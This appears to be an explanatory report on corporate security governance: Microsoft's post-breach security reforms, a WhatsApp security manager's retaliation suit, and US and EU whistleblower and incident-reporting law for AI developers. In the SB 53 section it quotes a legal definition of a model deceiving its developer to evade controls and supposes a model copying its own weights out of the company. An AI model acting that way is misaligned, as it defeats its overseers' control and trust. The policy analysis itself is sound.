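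The board could only make recommendations. It asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan with deadlines and hold leaders accountable for it. It also advised Microsoft to consider pausing new features across its cloud and products until it had substantially improved security, so that feature work would not compete with security work for resources. The board wrote that in every case Microsoft should assess and deal with security risks before releasing a new feature.

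Bill Gates, Microsoft's founder, had told staff much the same in a 2002 memo. He wrote that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security. Former employees told ProPublica that the memo transformed the company at first, but that the response centre then gradually lost influence.

### The powers that came with the Secure Future Initiative

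Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative, its company-wide security programme, in November 2023, while the board was still investigating. It expanded the programme in May 2024, a month after the board's report came out. Most of the published material is about engineering, but the initiative also changed who could make which decisions.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, set the general rule in *Prioritizing security above all else*, a memo to all employees. When security conflicts with another priority, he wrote, "your answer is clear: Do security." He added that this would sometimes mean putting security ahead of new features or support for old systems. Smith (2024) quoted the memo's main line in *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, his written testimony to a House committee.

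An engineer like Harris could usefully quote that sentence to a product manager. It would not have settled his case, though, because the response centre had decided that the flaw he reported did not cross a security boundary, so a manager could say there was no security problem to weigh against sales.

Deputy CISOs are security executives who answer for particular parts of the company. According to Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report*, they cover 13 areas, including AI, the Azure cloud, identity (which covers logins) and gaming. They and the CISO, Igor Tsyganskiy, form a council responsible for the company's overall cyber risk. The CISO reports the council's findings to senior leaders and the board of directors.

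Some deputies report to the CISO and others to the engineering division whose risks they oversee. A deputy inside a division hears about a product while engineers can still change it easily, and knows whom to ask. But the head of that division may have launch dates to meet, and probably has some say over the deputy's career. The 2024 report's description of the role gives deputies responsibility for risk, defence and compliance, but does not mention a right to stop a release. Some deputies also have other duties. For example, Microsoft has introduced Terrell Cox as both vice-president for privacy and compliance and deputy CISO for its security products.

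A deputy CISO might have helped Harris by giving him someone else to go to, since the council offers a route to senior leaders that bypasses the product team and the response centre. The route's success would have depended on whether the deputy for identity reported to the CISO or to the division that sold single login.

Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) announced that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress toward security goals. Since July 2024, every employee's performance review has also covered security. Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security* quotes an internal memo in which the head of personnel said this was not "a check-the-box compliance exercise".

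The change addresses a real problem. A former member of the response centre told ProPublica that people in the Azure cloud division earned promotions for building new features, not for fixing security bugs. But a performance review covers many things, and a manager can easily write a kind sentence about security for someone whose main achievement was a launch. Pay is probably the stronger incentive, if the board is willing to cut it.

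By June 2024 Microsoft had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work. It had more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers, so this was up to a third of their time. The figure could mean that 34,000 people left their usual jobs or that 100,000 each gave up part of the week. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), published in April, reported that the effort amounted to 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months.

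Smith also told Congress that Microsoft had added 1,600 security engineers in one fiscal year and would add 800 security jobs in the next. The borrowed labour was about 14 times as large as the two years' hiring combined. Ordinary engineers did most of the repairs because they knew the systems that needed repair.

Senior leaders review the initiative every week, and the board of directors gets a quarterly update. According to Smith, Nadella took overall responsibility for security himself. An employee whose concern is on the agenda no longer has to find a manager brave enough to raise it with senior leaders.

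Security staff's least visible power, setting defaults, may be their most useful. Microsoft has turned many of its security rules into settings that its engineering systems enforce. For example, it cut the life of personal access tokens, which engineers use instead of passwords, to seven days. Whoever sets such a default doesn't have to persuade every team to follow it. Microsoft also learned that developers tend to work around rules that slow them down, so it tries to design standards that also save them time. That isn't always possible, as the smart-card problem showed.

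### Whether Microsoft put features on hold

Smith testified that Microsoft was acting on all 16 of the board's recommendations that applied to it. The suggestion about new features was the most demanding, and Microsoft adopted a weaker version. Nadella told staff how to choose when security and a feature conflict, but he did not announce a general halt. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* therefore rejected the company's claim to the largest security engineering effort in history, noting that Microsoft had stopped development of its main software for the security drive that followed Gates's memo. The article also said that Microsoft was rushing to add AI to everything at the time, but that it seemed sincere about doing better.

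While a third of a company's engineers fix old weaknesses, the rest could create new ones. Still, stopping development completely would have been much harder in 2024 than in 2002, because Microsoft now runs online services that it has to keep changing.

### What had changed by 2026

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, reports that phishing-resistant login methods protected 99.97 per cent of the company's user and device combinations. According to the report, Microsoft had removed public access from more than 732,000 resources, and its engineers had fixed more than 550,000 serious flaws in open-source software. More than 99 per cent of full-time employees had completed the required training, but this reflects only that the training was compulsory. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives at their target, three close to it and twelve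 with significant progress.

Microsoft's own security figures are hard to compare over time because the measures change. In September 2024, 85 per cent of the pipelines that build its commercial cloud software used centrally controlled templates. In July 2026, Microsoft reported that it had blocked 83 per cent of pipelines from fetching software from unapproved sources.

Microsoft had removed 730,000 unused or substandard apps by May 2024. It gave the same figure in September, so its security project had apparently removed no more in those four months, though engineers may have been busy with something else. By July 2026 the total was 1.4 million. Outsiders can ask about the pause because Microsoft publishes the figures.

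Later events are mixed evidence. In January 2024, two months after the initiative began, Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into its corporate email. Nearly two months later, it admitted that the hackers had also reached source code and internal systems. They had entered through an old test account without multifactor authentication, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*. By September, Microsoft had deleted 5.75 million inactive tenants, which are separate areas of its cloud like the one that held the test account. Hardly anyone would have objected to deleting them, but Microsoft made this a priority only because of an intrusion.

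In July 2025, hackers linked to China broke into many organisations' own SharePoint servers, which run Microsoft's document-sharing software, through a flaw that Microsoft's first patch had not fully fixed. That year, ProPublica also reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain sensitive US government systems. According to the Online Journalism Awards entry for that series, federal rules limit access to such systems to US citizens and permanent residents. Nobody has shown that using engineers in China led to a theft, but a company that always chose security over convenience would have ended the practice before reporters asked about it.

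The initiative was supposed to make such failures rarer, but nobody can count the intrusions it prevented. Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, reported in September that Microsoft's leaders say they are seeing results, though they would be expected to say so. Still, the changes to logins and old accounts are substantial and close the kinds of gaps the Russian hackers used.

### Who heads security now

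Hayete Gallot has been executive vice-president for security since February 2026 and reports directly to Nadella. She came from Google Cloud, where she was president of customer experience, and had previously spent more than 15 years at Microsoft in engineering and sales. Her predecessor, Charlie Bell, had built the security organisation and led the initiative. Nadella wrote in *Updates in two of our core priorities* (2026) that Bell wanted to return to engineering and would work on the quality of Microsoft's products.

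Gallot reports directly to the chief executive, which is about the strongest reporting line possible, but her job is largely to sell security. In his message, Nadella praised the growth of Microsoft's security products and made her accountable for them. He did not mention the CISO, who looks after the company's own defences, so it is unclear how far the change affected that work.

*Microsoft's New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarised a report by The Information that Gallot was reorganising the security business around AI products in July, with several hundred layoffs. One aim was to win some of the money that customers were spending with Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft declined to comment. The report concerned products, and there is no sign that Microsoft cut the staff who protect its own systems.

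A security chief who also sells security products has a large budget and the attention of senior colleagues because her division earns money. But she also has a reason to charge for protections that customers may need because of the company's own mistakes. Microsoft charged for the log that revealed the 2023 theft, and after SolarWinds it sold a way to detect forged tokens as an add-on. The review board told cloud companies to stop charging extra for basic logs, and noted that Microsoft had recently begun to change.

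### What younger AI companies could copy

Microsoft's reforms followed unusually strong pressure. The hackers had stolen email from a government that was also its customer, a board of outside experts publicly found Microsoft at fault, and Smith then had to answer to a congressional committee. SolarWinds had also embarrassed Microsoft, but no comparable reform followed. In 2021 Smith could tell senators that the hackers had exploited no vulnerability in Microsoft's products. The review board made such an answer much harder to give, and it kept asking about the uncorrected post until Microsoft corrected it.

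Having the government as a customer did not always help Microsoft's security staff. When Harris gave his warning, fear of losing the Pentagon's business was a reason to keep quiet, and it became a reason for reform only after hackers stole officials' email.

A younger AI company that loses its model weights may have no customer in the State Department's position. The department noticed the 2023 intrusion because the stolen messages were its own. If a spy copies an AI company's weights, the model works as before for its users, and only the company can notice the theft. It can then decide whether anyone else needs to know, as OpenAI did with the 2023 forum breach. Companies face more pressure when outsiders are harmed, as when OpenAI reassigned engineers to security after the Hugging Face break-in.

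A company of 4,000 people could copy the deputy CISO role with only three or four deputies, one of them in research. At OpenAI, a research deputy might have connected the warning signs of May and June 2026. Weekly reviews by senior leaders take only a few hours of their time, although those hours are scarce during a race to release models.

Security bonuses would probably work less well at a young company. Suppose an executive there owns shares worth $20 million and expects a prompt launch to raise their value by 5 per cent, or $1 million. A $300,000 bonus for meeting security goals would not outweigh that gain. The directors would have to make some of the executive's shares depend on security.

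Younger companies also have less to repair. Microsoft's failures involved a seven-year-old key and a forgotten test account, and it had to search decades of software for similar problems. A company founded in 2015 or 2021 should need far fewer engineers to reach the same standard, although OpenAI's huge code repository suggests that a few years of fast growth can also leave a lot to clean up.

The review board would be the hardest part to replace. An AI company can invite an outside evaluator, as OpenAI invited METR, but the company then chooses the evaluator and decides what it may see. Microsoft cooperated with the board but did not choose its reviewers.

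## A security manager's lawsuit against Meta and the laws on retaliation

Attaullah Baig sued Meta seven months after it told him he was losing his job, whereas Andrew Harris told reporters about Microsoft almost four years after he left. Baig had managed security work at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. His case has nothing to do with AI models, but Meta also builds them, and a security manager in its AI division whom the company overruled and then dismissed would depend on many of the same laws.

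### What Baig says happened

Baig joined WhatsApp in September 2021 after security jobs at PayPal, Capital One and Whole Foods. According to CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* (2025), he soon ran an exercise with Meta's central security team in which staff played attackers. He says it showed that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to users' personal data and could copy it without leaving a trace. Because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, his complaint concerns the information around them.

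He first raised this with his supervisors, then with a group of executives in August and September 2022. He told them that WhatsApp had 10 engineers working on security, while companies of its size usually had around 200. He also said that it had no inventory of the user data it collected, could not locate all of it, and did not log which engineers looked at it. He believed this breached a 2020 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which had fined the company $5 billion and told it to protect privacy better.

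Baig says that three days after he first disclosed his concerns, his supervisor told him he was performing badly. The same supervisor had praised him three months earlier. In September 2022 his rating fell to "Needs Support", and he says later reviews cited his security complaints as a reason for marking him down. Another manager allegedly called a report that executives had requested "the worst doc I have seen in my life".

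In January 2024 Baig wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and to its general counsel, accusing the central security team of falsifying reports to hide decisions not to fix known risks. In November he sent a tip to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports that he told Zuckerberg about the tip in December. In January 2025 he told Meta that he had also complained of retaliation to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the labour department. In February Meta put him on a list of performance-based layoffs.

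### Meta's reply and the labour department's finding

Meta says it dismissed Baig for poor performance. A WhatsApp vice-president, Carl Woog, called the suit a "familiar playbook" in which a dismissed employee makes distorted claims. Another spokesperson, Zade Alsawah, said that Baig was a first-level software engineering manager with several directors above him and had never been head of security, the title Baig uses. Baig's lawyer responded with a press release and emails from Meta employees that used that title.

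He may well have been called head of security in conversation while formally being a first-level manager. His grade affects how to interpret Meta's refusals. If more senior security staff had considered the same weaknesses and accepted them, Meta overruled a junior manager on a judgement call. If he was the most senior person responsible for WhatsApp's security, Meta ignored the person it had hired to make that decision.

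OSHA, which handles retaliation complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, sided with Meta. In a letter of 13 February 2025, it told the parties that Baig had not made even a preliminary case. It thought his reports probably did not qualify for protection, and that "there is no reasonable expectation of a nexus" between them and his treatment. The main reason was that Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour in the meantime, according to documents Baig himself had supplied.

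That counts against him, but less than it might seem, because he says the bad reviews were the retaliation, and his file would contain many of them whichever side is right. A second letter, in April, notified him of the dismissal and of his right to appeal. He states in his suit that more than 180 days had passed "without a final decision", after which an employee may move such a claim to federal court. A dismissal still open to appeal isn't final, so his statement is compatible with Meta's letters.

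He has had no more success in court. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case but allowed him to try again, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reported. By late October he was on the fourth version of his complaint, and Meta had asked the judge to end the case permanently, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. No ruling on that request is known. In more than a year of litigation, the court has considered only whether his claims, if true, would show that Meta broke the law, so nobody has yet tested his claim that 1,500 engineers could take whatever they wanted.

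### Securities law and the misled shareholder

Baig had to argue about shareholders because Congress never wrote a general law to protect people who report bad security. Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee of a listed company who reports what he reasonably believes to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a violation of "any provision of Federal law relating to fraud against shareholders". Too many engineers with access to a database is not on that list. A security employee has to connect the weakness to the fraud, roughly as follows:

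1. The company has a serious weakness.
2. It told investors something that the weakness makes misleading, or broke an SEC rule on what it must disclose.
3. The employee reported that problem, and not only the weakness.
4. The managers who punished the employee knew about the report.
5. The report contributed to the punishment.

Baig has had most trouble showing that the law protected his reports. Beeler found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported breaches of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosure, and had not set out the elements of securities or wire fraud. She also rejected the claim that his reports concerned Meta's internal accounting controls (Kim, 2026, *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*). Meta now also argues that the managers responsible did not know he had done anything the law protects.

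A company can win with that kind of argument even when the employee had reason to worry about investors. *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim* (Berkman, 2026) describes an executive at another listed technology company who said his employer fired him for objecting to misleading claims about a "real-time" product. The judge accepted that the executive reasonably believed shareholders could be misled, but ruled for the company because he had not shown that it knew he was engaging in protected whistleblowing.

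The safest course for a security manager is therefore to tell the person in charge, in writing, that the company is misleading its investors. Few would do this in an ordinary dispute about access to a database, because it amounts to accusing colleagues of fraud, and the manager still needs those colleagues to fix the problem.

Sarbanes-Oxley also covers only companies with public investors, which include Meta, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public, and their staff would gain this protection once they do. Until then, the main securities law for their employees is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which can apply to fraud at private companies and pays informants a share of large penalties. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that its protection against retaliation covers only people who have gone to the SEC. Someone who raises the problem internally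 first, as most employers want, has no claim under it if the company fires them before they go to the SEC.

### Who and what California's SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties.

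The law protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that this is too narrow, and for security staff the objection is sound. An engineer whose job is to guard model weights almost certainly qualifies, because the first kind of critical safety incident in the law is theft of weights with harmful results. An engineer who looks after laptops and the staff chat system might qualify. A product engineer who notices that half the company can access the weights does not, because managing that risk is not his job. Baig would not have qualified either, because he protected messaging data.

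The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits protection to employees with "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer has violated the act or that its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve the model giving "expert-level assistance" with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control" of its developer or user.

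This part of the law also limits who can receive a protected disclosure. The recipient must be the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to "investigate, discover, or correct" the problem. Journalists, private evaluators, and foreign bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do not qualify. The provision would not have protected the contacts with outside safety organisations that figured in OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals.

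A violation of the act is the more useful of the two subjects for security staff. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes, among other things, its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". If the company publishes a rule that two people must approve every access to the weights, then lets a research team skip it, it has arguably broken state law. A covered employee can report that to the attorney general without showing that anyone is in danger. But the company writes the framework itself, so it can describe its practices too loosely for a manager to catch a violation, and it may redact details to protect its cybersecurity.

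California does not routinely inspect companies to check that they follow their own frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

### Would OpenAI have had to report the 2023 breach?

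A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The act defines four kinds:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury".
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
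- A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The hacker who got into OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 took discussions of its technology but no weights, and no one was hurt, so the breach fits none of the four. The act would probably not have applied to OpenAI anyway, because outside estimates put the computing used to train GPT-4, its best model then, at about a fifth of the threshold. If the same thing happened today, OpenAI's executives could, under this law, tell only their staff and directors, as they did in 2023.

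The first definition directly excludes a theft of weights that injured no one. The second excludes it too, even though the act counts intangible property and a leading model may be worth far more than $1 billion. The loss has to come from an incident in which the model assists with a weapon, acts without supervision or escapes control, and a spy who copies a file meets none of those conditions. The act also requires a warning within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death, but only if it is already a critical safety incident, so stolen weights do not trigger this rule until someone has been hurt.

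If an AI model deceived its developer to copy its own weights out of the company, the incident could fall under the fourth definition even if no one was injured. A company might therefore have to report a theft by a model to California but not the same theft by a foreign government.

The whistleblowing rules use a slightly wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition helps decide who is a covered employee but does not expand what the company must report. The table shows how both parts of the law apply to a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

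| Event | Must the company tell the state? | Can a covered employee report it with protection? |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker reads a staff forum and takes no weights | No | Only if it reveals a breach of the act or a catastrophic danger |
| A spy copies the weights and no one is hurt | No | Yes, if the company had broken its published security rules |
| Someone uses stolen weights in an attack that injures people | Yes, within 15 days of discovering it | Yes, if the company had broken those rules or a catastrophic danger remains |
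| A research team bypasses the published rules on weights, and nothing is stolen | No | Yes |
| Too many engineers can read users' personal data | No | Not under this law |

The second row is the most likely to matter to a security team. The law lets the company keep the theft to itself, but an employee who believes the company broke its own rules may take the matter to the attorney general.

Other laws cover part of this gap. California requires companies to notify residents when hackers take certain personal data, so a company may have to notify people about a stolen customer list but not about a stolen model. SEC rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. Meta would probably have to disclose the theft of a valuable model under that rule, and so would Anthropic or OpenAI after listing its shares.

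### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

New York came close to requiring AI developers to report thefts of model weights even when no one was hurt. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required a report if the theft gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version closer to California's law and signed it that December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting "critical safety incidents". California's law uses the same term, probably with a similar meaning.

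New York employees who face retaliation can use an older and broader law, Section 740 of the state's Labor Law. It covers any employee, former employee or independent contractor who reports a suspected violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not managing the danger was part of their job. Illinois has had similar protection since 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the state's new law on frontier AI a first among the states. That law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit could do more for a security team than a right to complain, because employees can answer an auditor's questions without bypassing their managers.

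The European Union has stricter rules on theft than California, where a company might not have to report a theft that injured no one. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the equipment it runs on. The code of practice that accompanies the act sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, but the act still applies to it.

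Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and it sometimes protects people who go to the press, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time. But it works through member states' employment laws, so it would help a security engineer in Dublin much more than one in San Francisco.

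The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, fits security staff better than the other laws and bills discussed here. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors across the United States who report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning "any failure or lapse in security" that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire advanced AI technology. An open monorepo or a careless exception to the rules on model weights would meet that definition. The report would not have to involve misled shareholders or 50 casualties. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

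### The right to warn and OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees had described the same gap before most of these laws existed. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter on confidentiality agreements published on 4 June 2024, the OpenAI and Google DeepMind signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Baig's case illustrates the problem, since he is trying to show that a security weakness amounted to a breach of securities law.

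The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted a culture in which staff could criticise the company openly while protecting trade secrets. Their most far-reaching request was that companies not punish someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

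The first request was aimed at a recent practice. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI forecasting and policy there, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to the shares and was embarrassed by it, but Piper then published company documents containing such provisions with his signature on them. OpenAI released former staff from the clauses within days and said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

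An exit agreement that lets a company cancel employees' shares reduces their influence while they still work there. Someone who expects to own shares worth a million dollars, and knows they could lose them, has a reason to avoid becoming known as a troublemaker. Removing that threat probably helped people inside OpenAI more than a new hotline would have.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, which includes an anonymous reporting line. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses it had used in some severance agreements, and its scaling policy now includes a promise about non-disparagement. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advised developers that they might have to revise their employment agreements and internal reporting channels to comply with SB 53. No frontier company is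 known to have accepted the letter's last request.

### How much influence the laws give

An employee who wins a retaliation claim mostly gets money, and sometimes the old job back. Baig is asking for reinstatement, back pay and damages for distress, none of which would require WhatsApp to restrict any engineer's access. SB 53 lets a winning employee recover legal fees, but Tech Policy Press points out that it doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages. An employee who loses valuable unvested shares may be disappointed even after winning, and the company will have had a year or two to do as it liked.

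Some parts of these laws do work earlier. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Under such a rule, a warning like Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo could have reached OpenAI's directors routinely, but only if he counted as a covered employee and the danger met the legal test, and both are doubtful. Anonymity also offers little protection in a small team. If only six people know that a server is badly protected, the manager who receives the complaint knows that one of them probably made it.

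A published framework does more to strengthen a security engineer's position. When an engineer tells a research lead that an exception is unwise, the lead can weigh that opinion against a deadline. But if the engineer says the exception would breach a commitment the company must by law keep, it becomes a question for the legal department, and company lawyers tend to be cautious. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for these companies, but an investigation would expose company emails, which executives dislike more than the fine.

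The same pressure can work against security staff. Lawyers who know that every promise is enforceable will want fewer and vaguer ones. Anthropic turned several firm security requirements into recommendations in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, which may fully explain the change, but any company's lawyers would now advise the same. Managers may also become more guarded with a colleague who has started to cite statutes. Much of a security team's daily influence depends on engineers bringing it their problems early, and engineers may stop doing so if they think the conversation could be reported to the attorney general.

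On balance, the protections add a little to the influence of the people who guard model weights and almost nothing to that of anyone else who notices a weakness. They help most when a security employee cites the published commitment in writing while the decision is still open and relations are good. A written objection also carries the least risk then, and the company could not later claim, as Meta does about Baig, that the managers concerned did not know.

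## How much difference one security hire can make

How much safer a company becomes when someone accepts a security job there depends partly on who would otherwise get the job. An excellent engineer who takes a post that an equally good one would have filled adds nothing to that company's security, although the other candidate may do useful work elsewhere.

### The case for a large effect

*AI security*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their work, makes the fullest argument that one hire can matter a great deal. It describes the combination of security skill and AI expertise as relatively rare, even inside frontier companies, and advises experienced security professionals to apply for jobs now instead of retraining first. The shortage dates back to at least 2019, when Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote in *Information security careers for GCR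 reduction* that they and the organisations they funded had trouble hiring security professionals who weren't already worried about global catastrophic risks (GCR). In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Heim also urged people with such worries to prioritise security.

The shortage of security staff is a weaker argument for the value of one hire at the richest employers. 80,000 Hours notes that frontier companies pay a lot, so they can usually fill an ordinary security post. It thinks demand is greatest in infrastructure security, hardware, and the verification of AI agreements, and for the few people who know both security and how modern AI systems work.

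One hire also adds proportionally more labour to a small team. According to Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp had 10 security engineers, so an eleventh would have increased the team's labour by 10%. One more person on a team of 200 adds only 0.5% to that team's labour.

Joining early also helps because some design choices become very hard to reverse. Suppose a young company keeps 5 projects in one code repository. Those projects can depend on each other in 10 pairs (5 × 4 ÷ 2), so an engineer who wants to separate them has at most 10 connections to repair. With 40 projects there are 780 possible pairs. Most pairs will share no code, but the work still grows much faster than the company. RAND similarly wrote in 2024 that adequate protection for model weights might need investment "starting today", well beyond what companies seemed likely to spend.

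Finally, some controls need management's agreement only once. After an engineer sets research machines to refuse outbound connections, researchers who want an exception have to ask for it, whereas an adviser has to persuade people again on every project. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that researchers may have to wait for approval even to run some experiments. Controls that strict protect a company well but also give its managers a reason to switch them off.

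RAND's paper on algorithmic insights suggests that most frontier developers may already follow the practices needed at the lower security levels. If so, a hire who can only put those practices in place would add little.

### The case for a small effect

Security advice has the least influence when a launch is near, as the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about testing found. Ladish, who had left Anthropic by the time he gave the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, said that what he called the incentive problem was one reason securing the weights was so hard. He praised the people working on it and thought they could succeed with a lot of effort. After an incident, a company will want a plan quickly and may take one it had turned down. But the person who wrote the plan can't know when that will happen, or whether the incident will be a theft that nobody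 can undo.

A security expert may also end up protecting other people's systems. In June 2026, Clint Gibler announced in tl;dr sec's *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security* that he was joining OpenAI to lead its "Cyber efforts", alongside Mike Aiello, a former CISO of Goldman Sachs. Gibler wrote that several future colleagues had told him, unprompted, that they felt a moral responsibility to help secure the world's software. That work may be extremely valuable, but it doesn't protect OpenAI's weights. OpenAI has also advertised for someone to build its cybersecurity sales organisation and "establish executive credibility in the market". A respected security expert could supply that credibility, but would then be using it to win over customers instead of OpenAI's researchers.

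The two kinds of work can be hard to tell apart. After the Hugging Face incident, Brockman's post *The Defender's Window* described how OpenAI was strengthening its own defences and also recommended OpenAI's security tools to everyone else, though he mentioned that competitors sold alternatives.

Some critics think a good security team can do harm by making a reckless company look responsible. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* (2024) called OpenAI manipulative and reckless, and argued that groups concerned about AI risk should stop giving it "free resources". The person who runs the job board replied that keeping OpenAI's models from leaking was still good for the world, even if security staff there lacked political power. 80,000 Hours had likewise guessed in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible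 the company is, and contrasted this with jobs in communications.

That reply is convincing about theft, because a stolen model does the same damage whether its makers were careful or reckless, and a reckless company probably needs the help more. It is less convincing about credibility, because big customers and investors look at a supplier's security, so a good CISO helps the company sell and raise money. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, calling all the leading companies' work irresponsible because nobody knows at what point it becomes catastrophic. It advises against joining any of them, even as an insider who could raise the alarm.

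*Peter Jordan's quick takes* argues that better security is itself dangerous because it raises the reward for racing ahead. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, so few would invest in it. Jordan calls this a "hot take" and argues from an extreme case, and the companies are already racing with defences that spies could probably beat. One more security engineer is unlikely to change how much they invest, but could prevent a theft that would bring another competitor into the race.

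### What gives security chiefs influence in other industries

Most research on CISOs concerns ordinary companies, and much of it is about whom the CISO reports to. *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026) describes a survey of 662 CISOs by the research firm IANS and the recruiters Artico Search. In 2025, 64 per cent of them reported to someone in IT and 36 per cent to a business leader such as the chief executive or general counsel. Material-Incidents' *CISO Reporting Structure* used the annual filings of 432 listed American companies that named the CISO's boss. In nearly 40 per cent of these companies, the boss was the chief information officer (CIO), who runs a company's IT, and in another 31 per cent it was the chief executive, chief risk officer or chief technology officer. Fortune (2024) cited interviews with 50 security executives, a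 quarter of whom reported to the CIO.

Having the CISO report to the CIO creates a conflict. Infosecurity Magazine's *Can the CISO Reporting Line Reveal Intel on Data Breach Causation?* says that a good CIO wants to collect as much valuable data as possible, while a good CISO wants to keep the amount small. In an AI company, the equivalent boss would be a head of research who wants many people to have access to the best models.

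It is much less clear that a better reporting line produces better security. Forrester's *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs* claims that CISOs who report to the chief executive run better programmes. But IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) notes that this arrangement occurs mainly where the company already considers security critical to its success, which would explain the better programmes just as well. In 2014, after a huge theft of card data, the retailer Target hired a CISO who reported to its CIO, and experts disagreed about whether the reporting line mattered. One of them, John Pescatore, said there was "zero real-world correlation", but a reply on the BreachExchange mailing list said that data did show a benefit from reporting to someone other than the CIO.

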